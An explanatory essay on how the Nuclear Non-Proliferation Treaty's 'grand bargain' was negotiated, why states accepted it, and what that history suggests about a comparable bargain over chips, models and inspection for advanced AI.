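# The "grand bargain" of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and whether a similar bargain can govern advanced AI

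## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty says and how it was agreed

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is an agreement in which most of the world's states promise not to build or acquire nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. In *Negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Popp, Horovitz and Wenger (2017) count 190 signatories and call it the most successful arms control treaty in history, though the title of their introduction calls the result a "discriminatory regime". The treaty is discriminatory in that it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member.

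Diplomats usually explain the treaty as an exchange, the "grand bargain". States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to admit inspectors. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, such as power reactors, and a promise by the armed states to negotiate on disarmament. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed a similar exchange, in which states that accept inspection and limits on the most powerful AI systems would receive advanced chips, access to models or a share of the income. Whether such a bargain could work for AI depends partly on AI itself, and partly on what the treaty's members actually exchanged and how they came to agree on it.

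### From Atoms for Peace to the Irish resolution

American policy began with the far more sweeping Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations (UN) in 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and licensed and inspected the rest. The plan was never adopted, and *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) traces the later, narrower efforts to that failure. Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat, sat in his country's delegation in Geneva during the decisive years of the NPT talks, and his history is still among the fullest records of them.

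On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower took a different approach before the UN General Assembly. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) conceded that the American monopoly was over and that other states, "possibly all others", would eventually acquire the knowledge. He proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency. The agency would guard the material and allot it to medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity for countries short of power. Eisenhower favored this plan partly because governments could start small and avoid the "irritations and mutual suspicions" he expected from any attempt to agree first on a worldwide system of inspection.

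This plan lacks half of the later bargain, because the recipients would get nuclear material without renouncing anything in return. The armed states would begin to shrink their stockpiles by giving some away.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote civil nuclear technology and inspect its use. Siracusa notes in *Eight Pillars of the Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime* that the agency first monitored Atoms for Peace projects and took on its supporting role in the NPT later. In those early years, states accepted inspections and limits as a condition of receiving foreign nuclear help.

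Meanwhile Ireland had raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN as a separate problem. In 1958 its Minister for External Affairs, Frank Aiken, argued that the danger grew geometrically with the number of nuclear-armed states. He said that a few great powers had much to lose in a nuclear war, while a small state had less to lose and might be tempted by the temporary advantage. A revolutionary group with a bomb could also draw the great powers into a war. Aiken wanted the nuclear-armed states to promise not to hand over weapons, and the other states to promise not to make them. The two promises had to be made together, because a country that feared its rival would be given nuclear weapons would start building its own.

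Aiken had American transfers in mind. Experts of the late 1950s worried about the nuclear weapons that the United States was supplying, or proposing to supply, to West Germany and other NATO members under shared control. They gave little thought to countries like North Korea or Iran having uranium and centrifuges, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of lecture notes on the treaty. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States decided to place missiles in Europe and arranged with more than half of its NATO allies to store warheads there, for release to NATO commanders if war came. A ban on transfers threatened those arrangements, and the United States abstained on Irish texts in 1958 and 1960.

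The objections that delegates raised in 1958 have been raised ever since. France, which was about to test its own bomb, would not accept exclusion from the nuclear powers while they went on adding to their stockpiles. Argentina's delegate objected to giving legal approval to a gulf between great and small states. The American representative, Henry Cabot Lodge, refused any obligation that nobody could verify. Aiken answered in a 1961 article, which Shaker summarises. He argued that a state that gives up the bomb to get others to do the same is serving its own vital interests, and that keeping such an agreement might be so plainly in everyone's interest that complete physical controls would be unnecessary.

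On 4 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted the Irish resolution. It called for an international agreement under which nuclear states would not relinquish "control" of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them, and other states would neither manufacture weapons nor acquire control of them. This exchange of promises is the oldest part of the treaty. The word "control" was meant to win the American vote, because it allowed warheads under American control to stay in Germany. The operative text did not offer the non-nuclear states reactors or disarmament, although Shaker thinks the whole idea rested on an assumption that the nuclear states would disarm in the foreseeable future.

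### The balance of obligations and the superpowers' drafts

China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had each put forward a draft treaty, the American one on 17 August 1965 and the Soviet one on 24 September. The main forum was the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which the two countries chaired jointly. Its members included eight non-aligned countries: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. France left its seat empty. Egypt's delegate at the UN, Ismael Fahmy, argued that governments should settle the principles before negotiating over any draft. He said a treaty that gave the nuclear powers privileges at the expense of the rest would be one-sided, and many countries would hesitate to join it.

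The General Assembly adopted the Eight's principles in Resolution 2028 (XX) on 19 November 1965, by 93 votes to none with five abstentions. The resolution called for a treaty that had no loopholes, set "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and was a step towards disarmament. The treaty also had to include workable provisions to ensure its effectiveness and leave regions free to ban nuclear weapons altogether.

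States disagreed about what would count as a balance. Sweden wanted a package that combined the ban on proliferation with a complete test ban and an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. India also wanted an integrated solution. Nigeria's delegate spoke of a "reasonable price" that the nuclear powers should pay, and had security in mind. The Eight covered their own differences with a formula that non-proliferation should be "coupled with or followed by" tangible steps to halt the arms race. This left unresolved the central question of whether those steps had to accompany non-proliferation or could come later. The United States sympathised with the feeling behind the principle but would not let disagreement over one measure hold up another. Pakistan abstained, and its delegate suspected that the ambiguity was deliberate. Peaceful technology hardly figured in this exchange,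 and negotiators came to treat it as part of the balance only later.

A dispute about Germany held up the treaty until the end of 1966. Washington had been promoting a "multilateral force", a jointly owned NATO nuclear force in which West Germany would have a share. The American draft barred the transfer of weapons to the national control of a non-nuclear state, but left room for a transfer to a group of states, which Moscow saw as another way for West Germany to get the bomb. According to Goldschmidt's *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, written while he chaired the IAEA's Board of Governors, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko settled the dispute in secret talks. The United States would drop the force, and the Soviet Union would tolerate American weapons on allied soil and consultation within NATO about their use. This agreement cleared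 the way for the treaty's core prohibitions but offered other countries nothing in particular.

The next dispute was over inspection. The members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, already inspected one another and did not want IAEA inspectors as well. Soviet negotiators thought that Euratom inspection would let the Germans inspect themselves. When the two superpowers submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967, they left the article on inspection blank. The American delegation learned that the Soviets had accepted a compromise on the morning of 18 January 1968, a few hours before the committee reopened. Euratom would keep its system, and the IAEA would verify that system much as it verifies a national one.

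Most of what the non-nuclear states had asked for entered the text in the last five months of negotiation. The draft of 18 January 1968 was the first joint draft with articles on peaceful explosions, disarmament and regional zones, and it expanded the article on peaceful uses. In March the chairmen made the wording on the arms race a little more urgent and provided for regular reviews. In May they amended the peaceful-uses article again, for the developing countries. They refused any change to the articles on transfer, acquisition and inspection. Shaker, who watched the amendments come in, calls the March improvements "very meagre" compared with the number of proposals.

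The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. Brazil, Burma, France and India were among those that abstained. A week later the Security Council adopted a resolution on helping non-nuclear members that were attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. This resolution, which is not part of the treaty, was the nearest thing to a security guarantee that they obtained. On 1 July the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 other countries signed the treaty. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) reports that intelligence analysts had warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build the bomb. The three sponsors had put off a conference of the non-nuclear states until the treaty was open for signature. When those states met in August,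 Goldschmidt found an atmosphere of "bitterness, disappointment and resentment". The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970. West Germany, Italy and Japan, the industrial countries whose membership mattered most, ratified it only in 1975 and 1976.

### Who owes what to whom

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has a preamble and eleven articles. Article IX divides the members into two classes by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. A country that tested later cannot count as a nuclear-weapon state unless the treaty is amended. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the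 parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party with a seat on the IAEA's board.

Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. They may still help one another with weapon designs. Goldschmidt doubts that any of this was a real concession, since with minor exceptions the nuclear powers had never wanted to share. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or receive help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", and the treaty does not define a nuclear weapon.

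Article III is the longest and most exact of the operative promises. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude an agreement with the IAEA for safeguards, meaning the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The safeguards cover all such material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control, whether produced at home or imported. The original parties among these states had to begin talks within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring their agreements into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection. In 1967 the United States and Britain voluntarily offered to open their civil plants to inspection, except those they would exempt on grounds of national security. Goldschmidt compares them to a traveller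 who may choose which suitcase the customs officers look into. The Soviet Union declined to make a similar offer.

He also saw that the NPT required more of countries than Atoms for Peace, under which they had accepted limits in return for assistance. They now gave up nuclear weapons and also opened all their nuclear activities to inspectors, so they pressed harder for compensation.

A second rule in Article III binds all members, with or without nuclear weapons. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material will be under safeguards. The rule also covers sales to countries outside the treaty. It is the NPT's only control on trade, and it means buyers must accept inspections to receive supplies.

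As compensation, Article IV preserves an "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II. All parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so undertake to cooperate in developing peaceful applications, with due consideration for poorer regions. This duty to help is less firm than the right, because the article sets no quantities, prices or deadlines and does not specify which states must help which others.

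West Germany, Japan and Italy cared most about the right. They feared commercial competition with rivals that faced no restrictions, and they were willing to renounce the bomb only if they kept complete freedom in the civil field. Goldschmidt summarizes their reading as "a nuclear explosion is prohibited, but everything not prohibited is allowed". On that reading, a member may enrich uranium and separate plutonium, the steps that yield bomb material, as long as inspectors can watch. West Germany acted on this reading the day the treaty entered into force, when it signed an agreement with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium by centrifuge.

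No country ever received the benefits promised in Article V. In the 1960s, amid much publicity, engineers in both superpowers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and free natural gas. By the end of 1966 the two governments agreed that no technical feature separates a peaceful explosive from a bomb, so the ban had to cover both. India and Brazil objected strongly. As a consolation, Article V promises non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful explosions without discrimination, at a price that excludes research and development. Committees and conferences worked on the details from 1970 to 1975, but the United States stopped its civil tests in 1973 and India set off its own "peaceful" device in 1974. In 1980 Goldschmidt was already calling the article a dead letter.

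Article VI is a single sentence in which every party, not only those with nuclear weapons, undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The Eight had asked for a complete test ban, an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, a freeze and then a reduction of stockpiles, and a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. None of these is in the operative text, and the preamble only recalls an earlier resolve to seek an end to all tests. Article VI sets no deadline, although the same states wrote deadlines in days and months into Article III.

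Article X allows any member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must tell the other parties and the Security Council what those events are, but it decides for itself whether they meet this condition.

These provisions are usually divided into three pillars: non-proliferation (Articles I, II and III), peaceful uses (Articles IV and V) and disarmament (Article VI). The word "pillar" does not occur in the treaty, and the division is not entirely clean, since the export rule in Article III limits the trade that Article IV is supposed to promote. No article makes one promise conditional on another. For example, no clause releases a non-nuclear-weapon state from Article II because the nuclear-weapon states have neglected Article VI. Whether the pillars carry equal weight is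 disputed. Nuclear Policy 101 calls the belief that they do "diplomatically convenient" and argues that it hides a conflict between the two worries that drove the talks: small nuclear wars that drag in the great powers, and arms races. ISSF, a forum for historians of international security, introduced a set of new archival studies as a challenge to the "simple but powerful story about bargains" told by people who work on the treaty.

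The negotiating record partly supports both camps. The superpowers settled the prohibitions between themselves, for reasons that had more to do with Germany than with any global exchange. But the demand for a balance had been in writing since 1965, before there was an agreed text, and the chairmen conceded Articles IV to VI because they needed other states to sign.

### The extension of 1995

Italy and other states did not want to bind themselves to the treaty forever, so Article X required a conference after twenty-five years to decide by majority whether it would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This gave the non-nuclear-weapon states leverage, because they could threaten to renew the treaty only for a fixed period and see how the nuclear-weapon states acted during it.

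The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The record of the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) lists three proposals, from Mexico, Canada and a group led by Indonesia. Canada's proposal, for indefinite extension, had 111 sponsors out of 178 parties, enough to win outright, but its supporters did not want to push it through. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group that followed the conference, reported at the time that many northern governments feared the treaty would lose its authority if the vote was contested. The likely alternative was a consensus on rolling extensions of twenty-five years each. The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, put together a package that no party would block.

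The 1995 agreement had three parts. The treaty would continue indefinitely, the parties would review it more thoroughly, with additional preparatory meetings, and they adopted a list of principles and objectives. In that list, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, they promised to complete a comprehensive test ban treaty by September 1996, to negotiate a treaty on fissile material, and to take further steps to assure non-nuclear members against nuclear attack. The nuclear-weapon states were to make a "determined pursuit" of reductions in their arsenals. The Arab states, led by Egypt, wanted the parties to address Israel, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. They got a weaker resolution than the one they had drafted, calling for universal membership and for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

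The nuclear-weapon states had made some of their concessions in advance. In April each of the five had issued a declaration on security assurances, and the Security Council had taken note of the declarations in a unanimous resolution.

On 11 May, 174 parties accepted the package without a vote. Rauf and Johnson describe its parts as "interlinked but not conditional". The extension made the treaty legally permanent, but the promises on testing, fissile material and arsenals were political, so the extension would stand even if the nuclear-weapon states failed to keep them. A dissatisfied member could still complain at reviews or leave the treaty, but it could no longer withhold renewal. The conference could not agree on a final declaration about how well the parties had observed the treaty in the previous five years.

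### The AI terms of the comparison

The AI proposals use several technical terms. Developers train a modern AI model by running very large amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting its internal numbers, the *weights*, until its predictions improve. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. *Training compute* is the total computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. By a common rule of thumb, training compute for a language model is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP.

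That much computation requires special hardware. An *advanced AI chip* is a data-centre processor built for this kind of arithmetic. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, one chip would take about 190 years to complete the training run above. Ten thousand of them, each working at 40 per cent of full speed, would take about two and a half weeks. Proposals for controlling AI often start with chips because large training runs need many of them, housed in large buildings with a large electricity supply.

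A trained model consists of its weights, which are a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model without repeating the training. A company can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access over the internet, which lets it refuse a customer or cut one off. If it releases an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights, and the company cannot retrieve the downloaded copies.

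## Why states accepted an unequal treaty

In early 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Carl Robichaud of the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy describes the study in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. China, India, South Africa and Israel did build the bomb, though not all of them by 1973. The other four also had the industry and the scientists to build it, but they joined the NPT instead.

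Scholars offer four main explanations for why states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them. These states may have given up the option in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The superpowers may have imposed this restraint together. American guarantees may have made a national bomb unnecessary, and American threats may have deterred states from building one. Or each state may have held back because it wanted its neighbours to do the same. Each explanation suggests a different basis for an AI treaty: a generous package of chips and models, an understanding between the United States and China, protection for allies, or reliable inspection of rivals. Many specialists, including Scheinman (2021), credit several causes, but these may not have mattered equally.

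### Payment for restraint

Many delegates in the 1960s asked for something in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. Henry Sokolski's lecture notes on the treaty for Nuclear Policy 101 collect their statements. Egypt's representative complained in 1966 that the non-nuclear countries would legally renounce the bomb while existing stockpiles remained, and wanted the treaty to state what the nuclear powers would do with those stockpiles. Nigeria had no nuclear power programme, but it wanted its scientists to be free to work in every field, including nuclear explosives. Tunisia's president thought his country was too poor ever to seek a bomb and would therefore be safe only in a disarmed world.

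The non-nuclear states got much less than they asked for. A large majority of UN members rejected Spanish and Mexican proposals to make nuclear aid mandatory. The drafters also refused Nigeria's request for an explicit right to leave if the treaty's disarmament aims were "being frustrated". Argentina's diplomats called the result "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

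If disarmament had been the main reason for joining, many members should have left as the arsenals grew. By Robichaud's count, the superpowers still had 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended. Yet only North Korea has withdrawn, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a review from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Another difficulty is that a country with no prospect of a bomb, such as Tunisia, gives up very little by renouncing it. The promises in Articles IV to VI made the treaty easier for governments to defend, but they do not explain very well why states that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to.

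### Collusion between the superpowers

A harsher account treats the treaty as a cartel, in which states that already had the bomb forced the rest to do without it. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the cartel and the grand bargain are each half of the explanation. Their game-theoretic model describes mathematically how each actor's best choice depends on what the others do.

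In the model, most states would rather live in a world where hardly anyone has nuclear weapons than in one where everyone does. They comply voluntarily, as long as they expect others to comply. A few states want the bomb regardless. If they get it, the rest have less reason to hold back, so the bargain would unravel if nobody stopped them. Only the superpowers can do this. Coercion takes considerable resources, and a superpower that acts alone risks having its rival exploit the quarrel, for example by offering support to the state under pressure. The superpowers therefore have to act together, and they can manage this only because they have to coerce a few determined states and not everyone.

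Coe and Vaynman chose the word "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at other states' expense. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but at the time each saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China got the bomb and became difficult allies. Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from documents from the NPT negotiations and a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. The reactions fit the model's predictions, and they conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

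Historians have accepted the collusion more readily than the explanation for it. Leopoldo Nuti, a Cold War historian and one of four reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), doubts that trouble with France and China drove the change. He argues that Moscow had worried about Germany all along, and that both sides needed a stable Europe once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. On this view, cooperation against proliferation resulted partly from détente.

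Nuti also draws on research by Balazs Szalontai to show that the Soviet effort was selective. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that a bomb in India or Pakistan "would not cause any serious international tension". Moscow refrained from criticising India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India might be useful against China. This evidence weakens the claim that the superpowers enforced a general rule, but is consistent with their cooperating where both saw a danger.

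Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, notes that the model assumes two superpowers, and asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The same doubt applies to any AI agreement built on this precedent. Petrovics (2026), in a paper for the Quincy Institute, writes that as rivalry returns, China and Russia are expanding their nuclear arsenals, the United States has approved a modernisation programme of nearly $2 trillion, and other states feel more pressure to arm while the tools for restraining them weaken.

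### Guarantees and American pressure

In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) argues that the United States played the leading role in nonproliferation. For seven decades, it worked to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among both friends and enemies, using tools including treaties, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action. It did so mostly out of self-interest, because every new nuclear state threatened its safety from nuclear attack and its freedom to act abroad.

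A security guarantee replaces the protection that a country's own bomb would give. An ally that trusts the American promise to defend it gains less from building a weapon, and risks losing that promise by doing so. Robichaud describes the arrangement as transactional. After India's test, the United States repeated its guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that would forgo nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own alliance, the Warsaw Pact.

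This explanation fits West Germany, Japan and Australia, three of the four states on McNamara's list that did not arm. It does not fit France, which belonged to NATO and built a bomb anyway, or Sweden, which had no alliance and gave up the option. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the 2017 forum, asks how much of the effect in West Germany and South Korea came from the guarantee and how much from the American troops stationed there.

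American pressure also gave way when other interests were at stake. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to the Pakistani nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". In a more favourable reading of such cases, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argue that when the United States failed to keep Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from the bomb, it made deals in which each agreed not to test or declare it, which reduced the provocation to their neighbours. Macdonald warns that if nuclear aid, nuclear sharing and secret deals with new nuclear states all count as non-proliferation policy, it becomes hard to say what would not.

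Rebecca Davis Gibbons used data to test American influence in the project that became her book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022). Almost every state belongs to the NPT, but many have not accepted the later agreements meant to strengthen it. Gibbons found that acceptance of these further commitments was significantly related to a state's affiliation with the American-led order, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Because the finding concerns states that had already joined, it helps explain how the regime stayed strong more than why states joined it. It is also a correlation, and governments close to Washington may want the same things Washington does. The reviewer for the Arms Control Association highlights Gibbons's warning that the regime weakens whenever the United States does not make it a priority.

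### The neighbours' restraint

In 1961 Sweden proposed that the UN ask its members under what conditions they would forgo nuclear weapons. Sixty-two governments replied the following year. Most wanted particular neighbours, or every state in their region, to renounce the bomb as well. A smaller number, including Italy, also wanted the superpowers to stop building up their arsenals. These replies are unusually direct evidence of what governments were thinking, but they came three years before there was a draft treaty to judge, and governments had no reason to reveal any secret plans.

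Their replies match Aiken's original argument that renouncing the bomb is in a state's own interest if others do the same. West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, defended the treaty in 1967 by arguing that a single new nuclear power could start a chain reaction. Canada's delegate accepted some discrimination against the non-nuclear states because the only alternative was the continued spread of nuclear weapons. Governments that thought this way accepted the treaty's inequality in order to limit the number of nuclear states, and Articles IV to VI reduced that inequality.

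Regional agreements offered the same thing on a smaller scale. In the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, Latin American states renounced nuclear weapons together, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed. Robichaud argues that such agreements let countries credibly assure their neighbours that they were not seeking the bomb, and so avoid arms races that none of them wanted.

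India, by contrast, stayed out of the treaty. China had tested a bomb in 1964 and would keep its weapons whether or not India signed. In 1967 India's external affairs minister complained that his country would suffer for its restraint, while China would lose nothing even if it joined. India might have found signing worthwhile if the treaty had disarmed China, which it could not do.

Restraint of this kind depends on what each state believes about the others. Kaplow (2014) argues that members use a regime's track record to judge how well it is likely to work in future, and that this matters most where states hold back in return for others doing the same. Exposing a cheat can therefore do harm. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) argues that publicizing nuclear violations raises the known rate of violations and makes other states feel more threatened, so governments that enforce the rules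 sometimes keep what they know secret.

### A condition for joining

The four explanations can all be true of a single state, and a simple inequality shows how they combine. Suppose a government is choosing between joining the treaty and building the bomb. Membership brings it peaceful benefits worth *b*, security from its rivals' restraint worth *s*, and guarantees from a protector worth *g*. The weapon is worth *w* and costs *k*. If other states have a chance *q* of catching the programme and would then impose a penalty *d*, the expected penalty is *q* times *d*. The government joins if

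*b* + *s* + *g* ≥ *w* − *k* − *qd*

Suppose, using invented numbers on an arbitrary scale, that the weapon is worth 10 to a state and costs 3, and that the expected penalty is 2, which could mean a one-in-four chance of losing 8. Arming is then worth 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. If the peaceful benefits are worth 1, rivals' restraint 3 and guarantees 2, membership is worth 6, so the state joins.

| What changes | Value of joining | Value of arming | Choice |
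|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 5 | Joins |
| No peaceful benefits | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| No guarantees | 4 | 5 | Arms |
| No restraint by rivals | 3 | 5 | Arms |
| No penalty | 6 | 7 | Arms |

The benefits matter least in this example because it gives them the smallest value. A state with few enemies and large plans for nuclear power might value them more than anything else in the treaty. More generally, a benefit can decide whether a state joins if the state is otherwise close to undecided. A country like Tunisia, for which a bomb would have been worth less than it cost, joins even if it gets nothing. A state that values the bomb at 20 would need benefits worth at least 10 to join, far more than most members receive.

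Rivals' restraint differs from the other terms because a state cannot be sure of it in advance. If the government in the example thinks its rivals will hold back with probability *p*, the value of their restraint falls from 3 to 3*p*. The condition becomes 1 + 3*p* + 2 ≥ 5, so the government joins only if it thinks *p* is at least two-thirds. Two identical rivals might both join or both arm, depending only on what each expects of the other. Inspection helps by raising *p*. A stronger guarantee lowers the probability required, to one-third if *g* rises from 2 to 3.

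Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that the foundations of American non-proliferation policy are eroding, and that the United States will have to "pay more" for its deals. One reason is that when guarantees become less credible and penalties less likely, either the benefits must grow or fewer states will find membership worthwhile. An AI bargain that began without alliances or enforcement would have to rely on benefits and on confidence in rivals.

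The condition treats a government as one actor with stable preferences, adds terms that may depend on one another, and omits states that neither join the treaty nor acquire nuclear weapons. It also has no separate term for the belief that a responsible state does not seek nuclear weapons, which would instead appear as a low *w*. Robichaud thinks this norm may matter more than guarantees, controls or pressure, because most members now see little use for the bomb.

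### Whether the treaty reduced proliferation

The treaty's effect is hard to measure because some countries would never have built a bomb anyway. They join readily and stay unarmed, so a simple comparison of members with non-members overstates the treaty's effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes these countries from states that wanted the bomb but gave in to pressure and inducements, and from states where one government signed and a later one wanted the bomb. The treaty restrains only the second and third groups, but all three have reason to present themselves as uninterested in nuclear weapons.

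Of 13 earlier quantitative studies, six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The data are also poor. States hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about when these began and ended, and there are so few cases that recoding a handful can change a result.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Their unit of observation was the country-year (one country in one year). They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT, given its characteristics, and then matched members with non-members that had similar values on this estimate and other variables. They used the behavior of the matched non-members to estimate what the members would have done without the treaty.

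Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a state outside the treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. If those risks stayed constant and each year were independent, the chance of pursuing them at least once in a decade would be about 50 per cent outside the treaty and 11 per cent inside it. They also found that membership had a significant effect on whether states acquired the bomb.

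Matching can only correct for what researchers observe. If a government's private wish for a bomb affects both its decision to join and its later behaviour, some of the difference between members and non-members comes from that wish. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge the problem, and calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical estimate so far, but doubts that any statistical method can settle the question, because countries did not join the treaty at random and history happened only once.

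The treaty probably restrained some states that might otherwise have acquired nuclear weapons. The evidence does not show which part of the treaty restrained them, because a country that ratified it accepted inspectors, reassured its neighbours and pleased its allies at the same time.

### Whether disarmament affects other states' restraint

People who agree that the treaty worked can still disagree about whether the nuclear-armed states' promise to disarm contributed to its success. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) sorts the arguments on both sides by the type of cause they rely on: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics or psychology. He compares the arguments but does not test them statistically.

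Nuclear states' failure to disarm might encourage proliferation directly, if their arsenals lead other states to arm, or indirectly, if governments that feel cheated over disarmament refuse to help enforce the rules against third parties. Some critics see no link because they think regional rivalries drive proliferation. Others expect disarmament to increase proliferation, since allies that lose confidence in American protection might seek their own bomb. In the inequality, a smaller American arsenal could raise *s* for one state and lower *g* for another.

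In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, his 2013 summary for the Belfer Center, Knopf points out that the arguments against a link between disarmament and non-proliferation rarely cover every case. For example, a state's regional rival may itself be a nuclear-weapon state, as China is for India. He thinks the strongest reason to expect a link is fairness. Non-nuclear states resent being asked to accept stricter inspections while the nuclear-weapon states neglect Article VI, and people who feel cheated sometimes withhold cooperation even when doing so harms their own interests. On the danger to alliances, he found in his research on security assurances that allies judge them more by the quality of the relationship and of defence cooperation than by the size of the arsenal. Knopf concludes that a credible commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for non-proliferation,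 but only modestly.

Christopher Ford, an American official who handled non-proliferation under President George W. Bush, finds this unconvincing. On his website, New Paradigms Forum, he observes that proliferation problems grew worse over two decades in which the superpowers' arsenals were plummeting. Knopf answers that non-nuclear states judge compliance by policies that would show an intention to give up nuclear weapons eventually, such as ratifying the test ban, rather than by the number of warheads. He may well be right about what diplomats say they want, but his answer makes the theory harder to refute, because even deep cuts in the arsenals may not count as evidence.

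In 2009, a bipartisan American commission cited by Reif (2013) doubted that unilateral cuts would influence North Korea or Iran. But it thought that other countries might show less restraint, or give less support to non-proliferation, if the armed states took no further agreed steps. This indirect effect is easier to believe than a direct one, because Washington's ratification of a treaty might sway a government deciding whether to join in sanctions, even if it is unlikely to sway one determined to have the bomb.

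### Whether the three pillars are equal

Lawyers disagree about whether the treaty gives disarmament and peaceful uses the same weight as non-proliferation. Daniel Joyner argues that it does in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011). The rules for interpreting treaties require a reader to consider a treaty's object and purpose along with its wording, and Joyner finds that the NPT's object and purpose include all three aims. He concludes that the nuclear-weapon states have misread the treaty by putting non-proliferation first, and that this misreading has served to justify adding conditions to civil nuclear trade and keeping their own arsenals.

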